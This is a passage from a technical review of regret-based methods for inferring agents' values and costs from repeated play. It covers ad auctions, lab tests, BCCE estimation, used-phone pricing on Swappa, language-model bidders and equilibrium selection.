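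A player in equilibrium has no regret on average, so every equilibrium satisfies the new assumption, as do many patterns of play that never settle. But the regret calculation holds the rivals' actions fixed, so it ignores how a different bid might have changed their later bids. An agent that gives up profit today to influence its rivals can therefore have high regret even if it reasons well.

Some algorithms guarantee that regret per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows, regardless of the payoffs. Hartline reviews the main ones, along with a natural rule that lacks this guarantee.

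- *Follow the leader* picks the action that has earned the most so far. Suppose there are two actions, and in each round the one it picks pays 0 while the other pays 1. It earns nothing, while one of the two actions would have earned at least 1/2 per round, so its regret never vanishes. An adversary can do the same to any rule that chooses among a fixed list of actions without randomizing.
- *Exponential weights* gives each action a weight that grows by a constant factor for every unit of payoff, and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. With k actions and payoffs between 0 and h, its expected regret is at most 2h × √(ln k / n).
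- *Perturbed follow the leader* gives each action a random head start and then follows the leader. The randomness makes it hard to exploit, and its regret shrinks at the same rate as that of exponential weights.
- *Exp3* is for agents that see only the payoff of the action they took. It tries random actions now and then, and scales up the payoffs of rarely chosen actions to make up for the missing observations. Its regret is at most 2.63h × √(k ln k / n).

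With three possible bids, payoffs between 0 and 1, and 10,000 rounds, these limits are about 0.02 for exponential weights and 0.05 for Exp3. An analyst who knows the agent's algorithm and the range of possible payoffs can use such a limit without knowing the agent's value. Without knowing the algorithm, the analyst can't assume that regret is low. A designer might reasonably choose follow the leader, for example, because it performs well when payoffs come from the same distribution every round. Hartline notes that it is related to a simple form of the Q-learning that economists use in studies of pricing algorithms.

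### The values that fit a record of bids

Suppose an agent enters the same first-price auction many times. Bids of 1, 2 and 3 win 20%, 60% and 80% of the time, and the agent always bids 2. If the item is worth v to the agent, its average profit is 0.6 × (v − 2). An analyst compares this with the average profit from bidding 1 or 3.

1. Always bidding 1 would earn 0.2 × (v − 1). This is no better than bidding 2 if v is at least 2.5.
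2. Always bidding 3 would earn 0.8 × (v − 3). This is no better than bidding 2 if v is at most 6.

If the agent has zero regret, its value is therefore between 2.5 and 6. If it may have regret of up to 0.1 per round, each alternative can be better than bidding 2 by up to 0.1, so the first comparison requires v to be at least 2.25 and the second requires v to be at most 6.5. In general, a regret limit of r allows values from 2.5 − 2.5r to 6 + 5r.

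Since the analyst usually doesn't know how well the agent has learned, Nekipelov and colleagues treat the value and the regret as two unknowns. They call all the pairs (v, r) that fit the agent's history the rationalizable set. A pair belongs to the set if, for every alternative bid b,

v × ΔP(b) ≤ ΔC(b) + r

where ΔP(b) is the change in the agent's chance of winning if it had always bid b, and ΔC(b) is the change in its average payment. For a bid of 3, the chance of winning rises by 0.2 and the average payment rises from 1.2 to 2.4, so the condition is 0.2v ≤ 1.2 + r.

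On a graph of value against regret, each alternative bid corresponds to a straight line and rules out every pair on one side of it. The remaining pairs form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. The values that fit a given regret level therefore form a single interval, and the analyst only has to find its two ends. The set is convex because the auction's payoffs are linear in the value, and it can be irregular in other games.

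The analyst needs to know the auction's rules and what would have happened at bids the agent never made, which usually requires the rivals' bids. The agent's value must also stay the same throughout the record. But the analyst needs no theory of how the agent learns or what it believes about its rivals, and needs only slightly more data than an equilibrium-based method would. With either method, halving the error takes roughly eight times as many auctions under the weakest smoothness condition that Nekipelov and colleagues considered.

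### Choosing a single value

When they need a single value, Nekipelov and colleagues choose the one that minimizes the agent's regret. They measure regret as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned, because one advertisement may bring in far more money than another.

This rule doesn't always produce a single answer. In the example, every value from 2.5 to 6 gives the agent zero regret. Variation in the bids can narrow the range, but it can also lead the rule to the wrong value. Suppose the agent's value is 5, and it spends the first quarter of the rounds trying out a bid of 1 before it settles on 2. Its average profit is 1.55, while always bidding 2 would have earned 1.8, so its true regret is 0.25. But if its value were 2.5, bids of 1 and 2 would be equally profitable, and its regret would be zero. The rule selects 2.5, half the true value, because it doesn't distinguish an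 agent that is exploring from one that is indifferent between the two bids. The true value of 5, paired with a regret of 0.25, is still in the rationalizable set. An analyst who knew when the exploration ended could also discard the early rounds.

### Advertisers on Bing

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to Bing's generalized second-price (GSP) ad auctions. The search engine ranks advertisers by their bids, adjusted by a score for each ad. An advertiser pays only when someone clicks, and the price is the lowest bid that would have kept its position. The unknown value is what a click is worth to the advertiser.

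They studied one week of data from nine accounts in the same industry. These accounts changed their bids often, sometimes several times an hour, so they were probably using software. Each account contained many listings, and each listing paired an ad with a search term and had its own bid. The same software probably managed all the listings in an account, so the researchers treated the spread of regret across them as evidence of how that software learns.

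In every account, almost 30% of the listings had a smallest possible regret of about zero or below. In a typical account, the smallest possible regret for the other listings was spread roughly evenly between 0 and 40% of what the best fixed bid would have earned. Nekipelov and colleagues concluded that bidding on some listings had settled, while bidding on others was still in a learning phase. Bids averaged about 60% of the estimated values, and tended to be a slightly smaller share on listings with higher regret.

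The advertisers' true values were unknown, so the study could not check the 60% figure. High regret means that no constant value per click would make the bids close to optimal. Learning could explain this, but so could experimentation, a change in a click's value during the week, or an advertiser's wanting something other than profitable clicks.

### A test with known values

Nisan and Noti (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, tested the method on people whose values they had assigned. In each of 24 sessions, five participants played advertisers in 1,500 auctions, one per second for 25 minutes. A click was worth 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins, depending on the player. The five ad positions had click rates from 2% to 38%. Half the sessions used the GSP rules and half used VCG, a format in which bidding one's true value is always best. Nisan and Noti told half the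 players their values and left the others to work them out from their earnings.

The players did not settle into an equilibrium. They changed their bids more often as the session went on, even under VCG with known values. Only 13% of the GSP auctions were consistent with the equilibrium conditions that one standard method relies on. But the players did learn, as their regret, measured minute by minute, fell to around 15% of the best fixed bid's earnings by the end.

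Nisan and Noti then estimated each player's value from the last 750 auctions. In the GSP sessions, the regret method had a typical error of 25.5% of the true value, compared with 28.9% and 30.6% for two equilibrium-based methods. Only the difference from the worse of the two was statistically significant, and that method's error fell to 26.8% when they left out a step that adjusts the bids to fit an equilibrium. In the VCG sessions, the regret method's error was 23.37%, and averaging each player's bids gave 23.38%. The weaker assumption therefore did not reduce accuracy, but it did not clearly improve it.

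All the methods did badly for players with low values. Players with the highest value lost less than 6% of what the best fixed bid would have earned, while those with the lowest value lost more than half. The low-value players bid too much, and in the GSP sessions the regret method's estimate of the lowest value averaged 137% of the true value. Nisan and Noti assigned the values at random, so the cause was the value players were given, not their ability. A player with a low value should usually end up in a poor position, and the researchers suggest that players found this frustrating and kept trying to win.

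If so, these players may have cared about winning as well as money. The method assumes that a bidder wants only profit, so it counts any pleasure in winning as a higher value per click.

### Quantal regret

Smallest-regret estimates also discard information about how quickly regret rises on either side of the chosen value. In *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2018), Nisan and Noti use all of it. They assume that people are more likely to play in ways that give them lower regret, but don't always minimize it. Their estimate is an average of all the candidate values, in which a value v has weight

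e^(−λ × regret(v))

Values that would imply high regret therefore get little weight. A very large λ gives the smallest-regret estimate, and a λ of zero gives the unweighted average of the candidates.

They illustrate this with a game in which two people each chose between two actions 200 times. One payoff, whose true value was 10, was hidden from the analysis. Assuming equilibrium gave an estimate of 13.7, and the whole number with the smallest regret was 13. But regret rose steeply above 13 and only gently below it, so the player would have lost little by playing this way if the payoff had been lower. This brought the weighted average down to 10.2.

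The method also did better overall. The table gives root-mean-square errors, which count large mistakes more heavily, for the advertising experiment (using all 1,500 auctions) and for 108 sessions of two-action games.

| Method | GSP, in coins | VCG, in coins | Two-action games, in payoff units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 9.73 and 9.87 | 6.46 | 3.41 |
| Smallest regret | 8.02 | 6.26 | 3.25 |
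| Quantal regret | 5.09 | 4.22 | 2.29 |

These results are less impressive when compared with a simple guess. The candidate values ran from 1 to 60, and guessing the midpoint of 30.5 for every player would have given an error of 8.85 coins. In the GSP auctions, both equilibrium methods did worse than this guess, and the smallest-regret method did only slightly better. Quantal regret did clearly better, but part of its advantage may come from pulling estimates toward the middle of the range, which happened to be close to the true average of 33. In the two-action games, quantal regret still worked well when Nisan and Noti allowed a much wider range of candidate values.

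Other models of human error do about as well. *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (Noti, 2021) compared quantal regret with four methods based on behavioral versions of equilibrium, one of which assumes softmax choice. On the same two-action games, the behavioral methods came close to the true payoff more often but also made more large errors, so quantal regret had a lower average squared error.

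### Predicting bids

Analysts rarely know bidders' true values outside the laboratory, but they can check whether the inferred values help predict later bids. Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, did this for thousands of Bing advertisers over two weeks. They estimated each advertiser's value by quantal regret and then fitted a learning rule. Their main rule, online gradient descent, moves the bid a small step in whichever direction would have raised the last period's payoff.

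When conditions were stable, the best machine-learning model used only an advertiser's two most recent bids and had an average error of 10.4%, compared with 12.0% for gradient descent and 27.4% for a model in which advertisers always chose the best response to the previous hour. Noti and Syrgkanis then trained the models mainly on night-time bids and had them predict daytime bids on days when daytime bids were clearly higher. Gradient descent now had the lowest error, at 16.5%, compared with 19.1% for the best model based on bids alone and 19.7% for the best-response model. But much of this advantage came from information about clicks and prices, and a neural network given the same information did almost as well.

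Changing the assumed objective also improved predictions. When Noti and Syrgkanis added a term for how visible the ad was compared with a target level, the average error in stable conditions fell from 12.0% to 10.8%. Predictions improved for 68% of the advertisers. This suggests that many advertisers care about visibility as well as clicks. If so, a model that includes only clicks would misestimate what a click is worth to them.

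An analyst may be able to predict an agent's action without narrowing its value to a single number. In *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents*, Alaei, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2019) keep every set of values that fits the agent's past choices and predict the action that is best for the largest share of them. They prove that following these predictions leads to regret not much higher than the agent's own. This also works in the first-price example, where the agent's value lies between 2.5 and 6. If the auctioneer stopped accepting bids of 2, the agent would do better with a bid of 3 if its value were above 3.67, and with a bid of 1 otherwise. Two thirds of the range is above 3.67, so the analyst would predict a bid of 3.

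*Advancing Ad Auction Realism* (2023) instead infers values by modeling the bidders' learning algorithm directly. This can give more precise answers than assuming a limit on regret, but only if the analyst models the right algorithm.

### From people to AI bidders

The laboratory results show that an analyst can estimate values without assuming equilibrium, and that the estimates get worse as regret rises. Estimates for software bidders should also get worse as regret rises, because allowing more regret widens the range of values for any bidder.

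The pattern of errors may be different for programs. A program running exponential weights doesn't get frustrated by losing, and its guarantee applies whatever its value is. But the guarantee limits regret in absolute terms, and a low-value bidder makes little profit, so the same regret can be a large share of its earnings. Estimates could therefore still be poor for low-value programs. The human experiments can't test this, and neither can the Bing studies, because although many of the bidders were probably programs, nobody knew their true values.

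Language models have no such guarantee. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) found that in most of the decision problems and repeated games it tested, the models' total regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, so their regret per round fell. The settings were simple, and after each round the models learned what every action would have earned. Bidders in real auctions often see only their own results. In Shah and colleagues' auctions, practice did not improve GPT-4o's bids.

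The range of values can become very wide for a bidder like that. Suppose an agent with a value of 20 bids about 85% of its value, as GPT-4o tends to, and so keeps bidding 17. Its two rivals also bid 85% of their values, which are spread evenly between 0 and 49. The smallest-regret estimate of the agent's value is 25.5, because 17 would be the best bid for that value. To include the true value of 20, an auditor has to allow for regret of about 27% of what the best fixed bid would have earned, and the bid then fits any value from 20 to about 39.

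An auditor who can run the agent in test auctions can assign it known values, measure its regret, and use the result as the limit when interpreting its bids in a real market, rather than guessing how much regret to allow. This works only if the agent learns about as well in the market as it did in the test. The test auctions should therefore include low values and give the agent no more information about its rivals than it will have in the market.

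## Recovering payoffs in any game played by no-regret algorithms

The method Nekipelov and colleagues applied to Bing requires an advertiser's payoff to be linear in one unknown value that stays the same throughout the record. A seller's cost, by contrast, may differ from item to item, and only the seller sees it. *Estimation of Games under No Regret* (Lomys and Magnolfi, 2024) extends the regret approach to cases like this. Its method works for any game with finitely many actions and can estimate how often each cost occurs.

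The method requires each agent to know only which actions it can take, its own private information (such as its cost that day), and its own payoff after each round. The agent does not need to know who its rivals are or hold any beliefs about them. The main assumption is that regret, the agent's shortfall from the best fixed action in hindsight, approaches zero as the rounds accumulate. Lomys and Magnolfi measure regret separately for each piece of private information. If a seller's cost is 4 on some days and 7.5 on others, they find the best fixed price separately for each cost.

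### Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium

The analyst sees prices but not the costs behind them. To infer the costs, the analyst needs to know which prices and costs can occur together once regret has vanished. They must form a Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium (BCCE), which is a joint distribution (how often each combination of actions and private information occurs) that meets two conditions.

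- *Consistency* requires private information to occur as often as the model specifies. If the model has A's cost at 7.5 on half of all days, the combinations that include a cost of 7.5 must add up to half.
- *Coarse obedience* requires that no agent, knowing only its own private information, could gain by committing to one fixed action.

In the pricing game, let f(a, b, t) be how often A charges a while B charges b and A's cost is t. Coarse obedience for A means that, for every cost t and every fixed price a′,

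Σ f(a, b, t) × [u(a′, b, t) − u(a, b, t)] ≤ 0

where u is A's profit and the sum runs over all pairs of prices a and b.

Suppose that B has a cost of 4 and always charges 8, while A charges 10 on 30% of days. A's cost is either 4 or 7.5. When it is 4, A earns 120 more by charging 8. When it is 7.5, A earns 20 more by charging 10. If the analyst guesses that A's cost is 7.5 on half of all days, one way to match prices with costs is this:

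| | A's cost is 4 | A's cost is 7.5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A charges 10** | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| **A charges 8** | 50% | 20% | 70% |
| **Total** | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The table meets the consistency condition, because each column adds up to 50%. But it fails coarse obedience, because A charges 8 on some of the days when its cost is 7.5 and would gain 20 on each of those days by always charging 10 at that cost. Any other way of filling in the table leaves A with a larger gain. The only guess that meets both conditions is that A's cost is 7.5 on 30% of days and that A charges 10 on exactly those days.

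Lomys and Magnolfi explain the word "coarse" with an imaginary mediator. The mediator draws a combination of prices and costs from the distribution and tells each seller only its own cost. Each seller then either accepts its drawn price without seeing it or commits to a fixed price it chooses itself. Under coarse obedience, every seller is at least as well off accepting. A finer test would let sellers see the drawn price before deciding.

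Every equilibrium of the game is a BCCE, but a BCCE also allows the sellers' prices to move together. Prices set by programs might move together because the programs react to the same past prices, or to news about demand that the analyst never sees.

### Vanishing regret and average play

The central theorem is that regret vanishes for every agent and every piece of private information if and only if the frequencies in the record converge to the set of BCCEs. Hartline gives a short proof for games without private information, and Lomys and Magnolfi extend the result to games with private information.

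The proof compares two ways of adding up the same numbers. To compute A's regret at a cost of 7.5, an analyst works out how much more A would have earned at some fixed price on each day with that cost, then divides the total by the length of the record. To check coarse obedience, the analyst works out the same difference for each combination of prices and weights it by how often the combination occurred. The two totals are equal, so if one is at or below zero in the long run, the other is too. Consistency follows from the law of large numbers, since costs drawn repeatedly from one distribution eventually occur as often as it specifies.

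Because the theorem holds in both directions, the BCCE conditions capture everything that the no-regret assumption implies about long-run play. An analyst who used weaker conditions would lose information, and using stronger ones would require further assumptions about the agents.

### Play that never settles

The theorem applies to average play, and even the averages may never settle. Suppose both sellers always have a cost of 6, which gives the pricing game its two equilibria. They both charge 10 for one day, 8 for the next 10 days, 10 for the next 100 days, and so on, with each spell ten times as long as the last. Neither seller ever has regret, because each price is a best response to the other's. But the share of days at a price of 10 keeps swinging between about 9% and 91%.

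Identification usually starts from a single set of true frequencies, which the observed frequencies approach as the sample grows. Under the no-regret assumption, the observed frequencies eventually get arbitrarily close to the set of BCCE predictions, but they may never converge to a single point.

Lomys and Magnolfi therefore define the identified set using the whole sequence of play. A parameter value belongs to the set if the observed frequencies get ever closer to the set of predictions consistent with that value, even if they never approach any particular prediction. In the example, suppose the analyst knows that the sellers have the same constant cost but doesn't know its value. Always charging 8 would change A's profit only on the days when both charged 10, and would not raise it if the cost is at least 5.5. Always charging 10 would change A's profit only on the days when both charged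 8, and would not raise it if the cost is at most 7. So the identified set runs from 5.5 to 7, no matter how the share of days at each price fluctuates.

The no-regret assumption is weak, so identified sets tend to be wide. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) notes that some form of no-regret play can produce any coarse correlated equilibrium (the version of a BCCE without private information), including some with very high prices. Yet two standard no-regret algorithms priced competitively in its simulations. An analyst who assumes only that regret vanishes therefore cannot rule out parameter values that explain the data through patterns of play that common algorithms may rarely produce.

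Assuming that agents have little calibrated regret is stricter and would narrow the set. Calibrated regret, which Hartline calls swap regret, is how much more an agent would have earned by replacing each action it used with the best substitute for that action. Hartline illustrates the difference with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which ties are very costly. Two players alternate between scissors and paper, so that one plays scissors whenever the other plays paper. Each wins half the time, and neither has ordinary regret, because no fixed move would have done better. But both have high calibrated regret, because each would have gained by playing rock whenever it played paper.

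An earlier draft with the same title (Lomys, Magnolfi and Roncoroni, 2021) built the method on calibrated regret. The 2024 version uses ordinary regret because that assumption is weaker and more algorithms satisfy it. The stricter assumption might not give sharper estimates, because calibrated regret takes longer to disappear. When an agent sees what every action would have earned, Hartline's upper bound on calibrated regret is the bound for exponential weights multiplied by the square root of the number of actions. With five possible prices, it is 2.2 times as large, so an analyst would have to allow for larger departures from perfect play.

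### Testing each candidate value

No real agent has exactly zero regret after a finite number of rounds, so the estimator allows for some regret. It tests one candidate at a time.

1. Choose candidate parameter values, such as a mean and standard deviation for a seller's cost. These determine how often each cost should occur.
2. Search for a joint distribution that has the observed action frequencies and the candidate's cost frequencies, and in which no agent could gain more than a set tolerance from any fixed action.
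3. Keep the candidate if such a distribution exists, and reject it otherwise.

In the earlier table, A gives up 20 on 20% of days, or 4 per day on average. A tolerance of zero rules out the guess that A's cost is 7.5 on half of all days, while a tolerance of 4 allows it. With a tolerance of 6, the analyst keeps every guess from 25% to 60% of days. The range extends further upward because A loses only 20 by charging the wrong price on a day when its cost is 7.5, but 120 when its cost is 4.

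With more players, prices and costs, the table becomes too large to fill in by hand. But each condition only adds up unknown frequencies multiplied by known numbers, so a computer can search all possible tables at once by linear programming. For each candidate, Lomys and Magnolfi compute the distance between the observed frequencies and the nearest ones the candidate allows, and keep the candidate if the distance is zero. In their simulation, they tested 10,000 candidates at about 0.4 seconds each. The number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of unknown parameters, so the method is practical only for models with a few such parameters.

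This test also requires the analyst to know everything about the payoffs except the parameters being estimated. For a seller, that means knowing how the chance of a sale depends on its own price and its rivals' prices.

### Setting the tolerance

Lomys and Magnolfi set the tolerance from the speed at which no-regret algorithms are known to learn. For an agent with a given piece of private information, their general formula is

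tolerance = R × √(ln k) × √φ × M / (α × √N)

Here R is the largest difference between any two payoffs the agent could get with that information, k is its number of actions, and φ is the share of rounds in which the information occurs. M is the number of possible pieces of private information, summed over all agents, and N is the number of rounds. The analyst chooses α, the acceptable chance of excluding a value that belongs in the identified set. Halving the tolerance takes four times as many rounds.

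The formula starts from a worst-case limit on an agent's expected regret and converts it into a limit that the agent's actual regret will probably stay below. The conversion uses Markov's inequality: a quantity that is never negative exceeds 20 times its average at most 5% of the time. This bound holds for any distribution but is very loose for most of them. Multiplying by M makes the limits hold for all agents and all costs at once.

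Lomys and Magnolfi present the formula as valid for agents that see only the payoff of the action they took, but its limit on expected regret looks too small for such agents. The limit Hartline gives for Exp3, an algorithm designed for this situation, has an extra factor of √k, where k is the number of actions, and a constant of 2.63. Together these make it about 5.9 times as large when there are five actions. The other steps are conservative, which may well make up the difference in practice, but an analyst who wants a guarantee should use the larger limit.

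An analyst who knows more about the agents can use a smaller tolerance. If an agent sees what every action would have earned and its payoffs come from the same distribution every round, its regret can shrink as 1/N instead of 1/√N.

### A simulated market

To test the method, Lomys and Magnolfi simulated two sellers that each chose among five prices from 4 to 8. In each round, each seller had a private cost between 0 and 6, drawn from an approximately normal distribution with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. Both used regret matching, an algorithm that picks each price with a probability proportional to the seller's regret for not having always charged that price. The analyst knew how prices affected sales and had to recover the mean and standard deviation of the costs from the price frequencies.

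With 4 million observations, the 95% confidence region put the mean between 2.83 and 3.15 and the standard deviation between 0.83 and 1.61. The estimate of the mean was already fairly precise with 500,000 observations, but the standard deviation could still have been as high as 9.30. A pricing program that made one decision a minute would take more than seven years to produce 4 million observations.

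The sellers learned much faster than the worst-case limit implies. In 500 simulated runs of 100,000 rounds each, their realized regret averaged about a tenth of the limit on expected regret and about a hundredth of the tolerance. When Lomys and Magnolfi set the tolerance from this realized regret, the region they got from 100,000 rounds was close to the true values and much smaller than the one they had got from 4 million.

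Lomys and Magnolfi could measure this regret because they built both the sellers and the market. An outsider who applied their figure to other agents could get a precise but wrong answer.

### Used phones on Swappa

Lomys and Magnolfi applied the method to Swappa, an online marketplace where independent sellers list used phones, with about $100 million in transactions each year. Their daily data on iPhone listings from July to December 2023 cover 4,980 sellers and 259,102 device-days, where one device-day is one phone on sale for one day. They estimated costs for the two largest sellers, which had 18,294 and 14,725 device-days.

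Phones differ in model, storage and condition, so Lomys and Magnolfi compared each price with a reference price for the same kind of phone on Decluttr, which buys, refurbishes and resells phones. A seller's action was how far its price was above or below the reference price, sorted into five bins. They used all the listings to calculate how the chance of a sale on a given day depended on the seller's bin and its competitors' average bin. This chance ranged from about 0.5% to 10%, and was higher when the seller charged less and when its competitors charged more. A seller's daily payoff was the chance of a sale multiplied by the difference between the price and the cost.

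The sellers' estimated average costs were $56 to $90 below the reference prices. The average markup (price minus cost) was $21 to $45 for one seller and $25 to $51 for the other, or roughly 4 to 10% of the average selling price of $506.

For comparison, Lomys and Magnolfi estimated markups at Gazelle, which also buys and resells phones itself. They recorded its selling and trade-in prices for 39 days and added 10 to 30% to the trade-in prices for shipping, testing and other costs.

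| Phone | Swappa seller 1 | Swappa seller 2 | Gazelle |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 13, 128GB, mint | $29–53 | $42–69 | $82–136 |
| iPhone 12, 64GB, good | $52–76 | $37–63 | $84–114 |
| iPhone 11, 64GB, good | $52–76 | $32–58 | $58–83 |

Gazelle's markups are clearly higher for the two newer phones, but for the iPhone 11 its range overlaps with seller 1's. Each Swappa seller has a single estimated distribution for the gap between its costs and the reference prices, covering every phone it sells. Differences between models within a seller's column therefore come from its prices and the reference prices, not from separate cost estimates for each model.

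### What the Swappa estimates assume

Lomys and Magnolfi have no direct evidence that either seller used AI. They chose the two largest because sellers that make so many pricing decisions seemed most likely to use it. Among the 15 largest sellers, 26% of price changes replaced a price set the day before, and 34% replaced one that had been in place for more than five days. Software could produce this pattern, but so could a person who checked the listings every few days.

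The estimates may not depend much on whether the sellers used software. The main version of the model treats competitors' prices as independent draws from a fixed distribution, unrelated to the seller's own cost. The seller therefore can't affect its competitors, and it has no regret only if it charges the most profitable price for each cost. Apart from the tolerance, this is an ordinary model of a profit-maximizing seller, and it could describe a careful person as well as an algorithm. The study therefore tests the method on a single-agent decision, although the theory covers strategic games.

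Competitors' prices on Swappa are unlikely to be independent draws, because the same phones stay on sale for days. In the appendix, Lomys and Magnolfi drop the assumption of independence, along with the assumption that sellers know what other prices would have earned. The resulting estimates of average costs are $66 to $91 below the reference prices for one seller and $73 to $103 below for the other, not far from the original estimates. With so little data, the worst-case tolerance would have been too wide to be informative, so they shrank it by the ratio of realized to worst-case regret in their simulated market. That ratio may not hold for real sellers of used phones.

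The study also assumes that the sellers want only profit, and it estimates only their costs. Suppose that a seller values each sale at $30 more than the profit it brings, perhaps because sales generate good reviews. Its payoff from a sale is the price minus the cost, plus $30, so it would set the same prices as a profit seeker whose cost was $30 lower. The method would then underestimate its cost and overestimate its markup, each by $30.

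The model also leaves out what an unsold phone is worth the next day. Suppose a seller paid $400 for a phone and expects to get $480 for it if it doesn't sell today. Selling it today for $500 brings in only $20 more than waiting, so the seller prices the phone as if it had cost $480. The inferred markup would be $20, although the seller makes $100 over the purchase price. This matters on Swappa, where phones took about ten days to sell on average. It also affects the comparison with Gazelle, whose estimated costs start from the trade-in prices it pays. If the Swappa estimates include the value of waiting, sellers' profits over their purchase prices are higher than the table shows, and the gap with Gazelle is smaller.

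Lomys and Magnolfi had no purchase records, which could show how large these errors are. The Swappa study is good evidence that the method can produce usable ranges from real prices, but weaker evidence that those ranges include the sellers' true costs.

### Language models and the no-regret condition

A language model has no built-in guarantee of low regret, because its objective comes from a prompt rather than a formal regret criterion, as Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition*.

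*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* found that regret per round fell in most of its tests, but it could not show this for GPT-4 in two simple tasks. In one, GPT-4 stated how likely it was to choose each of two options, and the environment then imposed a loss of 10 on the option it favored and no loss on the other. GPT-4's regret also depended on the format of the information it received. In another task, where the better option alternated for a while and then stayed the same, GPT-4 had negative regret when it saw the full history of losses, but much higher regret than standard algorithms when it saw only a summary.

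Models can also reason correctly and then fail to act on that reasoning. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 gave a correct rationale 87% of the time, but in 58% of those cases it chose the option that looked best among those it had already tried. A seller that behaves like this could settle on a mediocre price because it never tried a better one. An analyst who assumed low regret would then infer a cost that made the mediocre price optimal.

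Further training can lower regret, as reinforcement learning did for the smaller Gemma models in the same study. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) describes regret minimization as an unsolved problem for current language models and proposes training them directly to reduce calibrated regret. An analyst would have better grounds for the no-regret assumption if developers trained their pricing agents this way.

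More capable agents may break the condition for a different reason. Bichler and colleagues had language models compete on price with standard learning algorithms. Algorithms whose only feedback was their own profits needed between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle near competitive prices when they played each other, and the language models adapted quickly enough to profit from this slowness. Bichler and colleagues also report that the models sometimes passed up a profitable price cut because they expected it to lower their rival's future prices. Regret is calculated as if the rival's prices would not change, so passing up the cut counts as a mistake. If two such sellers, each with a cost of 4, both kept charging 10 in the original pricing game, the method would infer a cost of at least 5.5.

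The model's behavior also depends on what information the operator gives it and how it sets prices. In the same experiments, agents that set a new price every round after seeing the full price history, including their rival's prices, kept prices high when they played copies of themselves. Agents that received a summary and chose a set of price probabilities every 25 rounds moved toward competitive prices. A full history had lowered GPT-4's regret against a sequence of losses that did not react to its choices, but against a rival that does react, the same information can help an agent sustain prices that leave it with high regret.

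An agent that reasons better about its rivals may still violate the no-regret condition. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that language models reach equilibrium play if they update their beliefs about their rivals and learn to respond well to those beliefs. It tests this with Qwen 3.5-27B in five repeated games. But responding well over many rounds can involve the same foresight, so an agent can be in equilibrium and still have high regret.

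An auditor can measure a language-model seller's regret in a test market, as with bidders in test auctions. The test market must also give the seller the same prompt and memory it has in the real market, and include rivals that respond to its prices.

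## When one objective can produce several patterns of play

In the pricing game, two sellers with a cost of 6 each could settle on a price of 10 or 8, because both were equilibria. Even an analyst who knew the sellers' exact payoffs couldn't have predicted the price. Economists use the term equilibrium selection for whatever determines which equilibrium the players reach, such as a custom or an accident of how play began. An analyst who works backwards from behavior can easily mistake the effects of selection for a difference in goals.

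### Two agents with the same goal

In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent that cares only about its own payoff does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

Now suppose that each agent also cares about the other, and adds w times the other's payoff to its own.

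| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 + 3w | 5w |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 + w |

Against a cooperator, an agent does better by defecting if w is below 2/3, because 5 then exceeds 3 + 3w. Against a defector, it does better by cooperating if w is above 1/4, because 5w then exceeds 1 + w. So when w is between 1/4 and 2/3, each agent's best response is to do the opposite of what the other does. The game then has two pure equilibria (equilibria in which nobody randomizes), and in each, one agent cooperates while the other defects.

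If w is 0.5, for example, the defector's payoff is 5 and would be 4.5 if it cooperated. The cooperator's payoff is 2.5 and would be 1.5 if it defected. Neither gains by changing, so the pattern can last indefinitely. The two agents have the same goal, but an observer who sees that one always cooperates and the other always defects might conclude that the first is an altruist and the second an egoist.

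The behavior itself shows only that the defector's w is at most 2/3 and the cooperator's w is at least 1/4. An egoist with a w of 0 and an altruist with a w of 1 would fit, but so would two agents that both have a w of 0.5. If the analyst has separate evidence that the agents share an objective, their common w must be between 1/4 and 2/3.

These explanations lead to different predictions. Suppose the payoff when both defect rises from 1 to 2. Against a defector, a cooperator with a w of 0.5 would now get 3 by defecting and 2.5 by cooperating, so it would start to defect. A cooperator with a w of 1 would get 4 by defecting and 5 by cooperating, so it would keep cooperating.

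Selection also matters when the same agents meet repeatedly. Suppose both are purely selfish, with a w of 0, and have a discount factor of δ, so a payoff in the next round is worth δ times the same payoff now. Each cooperates until either defects, then defects forever. An agent that keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − δ). An agent that defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if δ is 0.5 or more.

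But both agents defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, whatever δ is. Two pairs of selfish agents with the same discount factor could therefore behave in opposite ways. An analyst who treated each round as a separate game would infer a w of at least 2/3 for the pair that cooperates and at most 1/4 for the pair that defects.

### When a model predicts more than one outcome

Economists encountered this problem when studying which firms enter which markets. In the early 1990s, Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss modeled entry as a game between two firms. *Econometric Analysis of Games with Multiple Equilibria* (de Paula, 2012) uses their game to explain the methods that followed. In the game, each firm knows both firms' profits, but the analyst sees only which firms entered.

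Suppose a firm that enters alone earns a profit equal to a random shock, which is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. If a rival also enters, the firm's profit is 0.5 lower. The firm therefore enters if its shock is above 0 when the rival stays out, or above 0.5 when the rival enters. The table shows the pure equilibria for each combination of shocks and how often each combination occurs.

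| | Firm 2's shock is below 0 | Firm 2's shock is 0 to 0.5 | Firm 2's shock is above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1's shock is below 0** | Neither enters (4/16) | Only firm 2 (2/16) | Only firm 2 (2/16) |
| **Firm 1's shock is 0 to 0.5** | Only firm 1 (2/16) | Either firm, but not both (1/16) | Only firm 2 (1/16) |
| **Firm 1's shock is above 0.5** | Only firm 1 (2/16) | Only firm 1 (1/16) | Both enter (1/16) |

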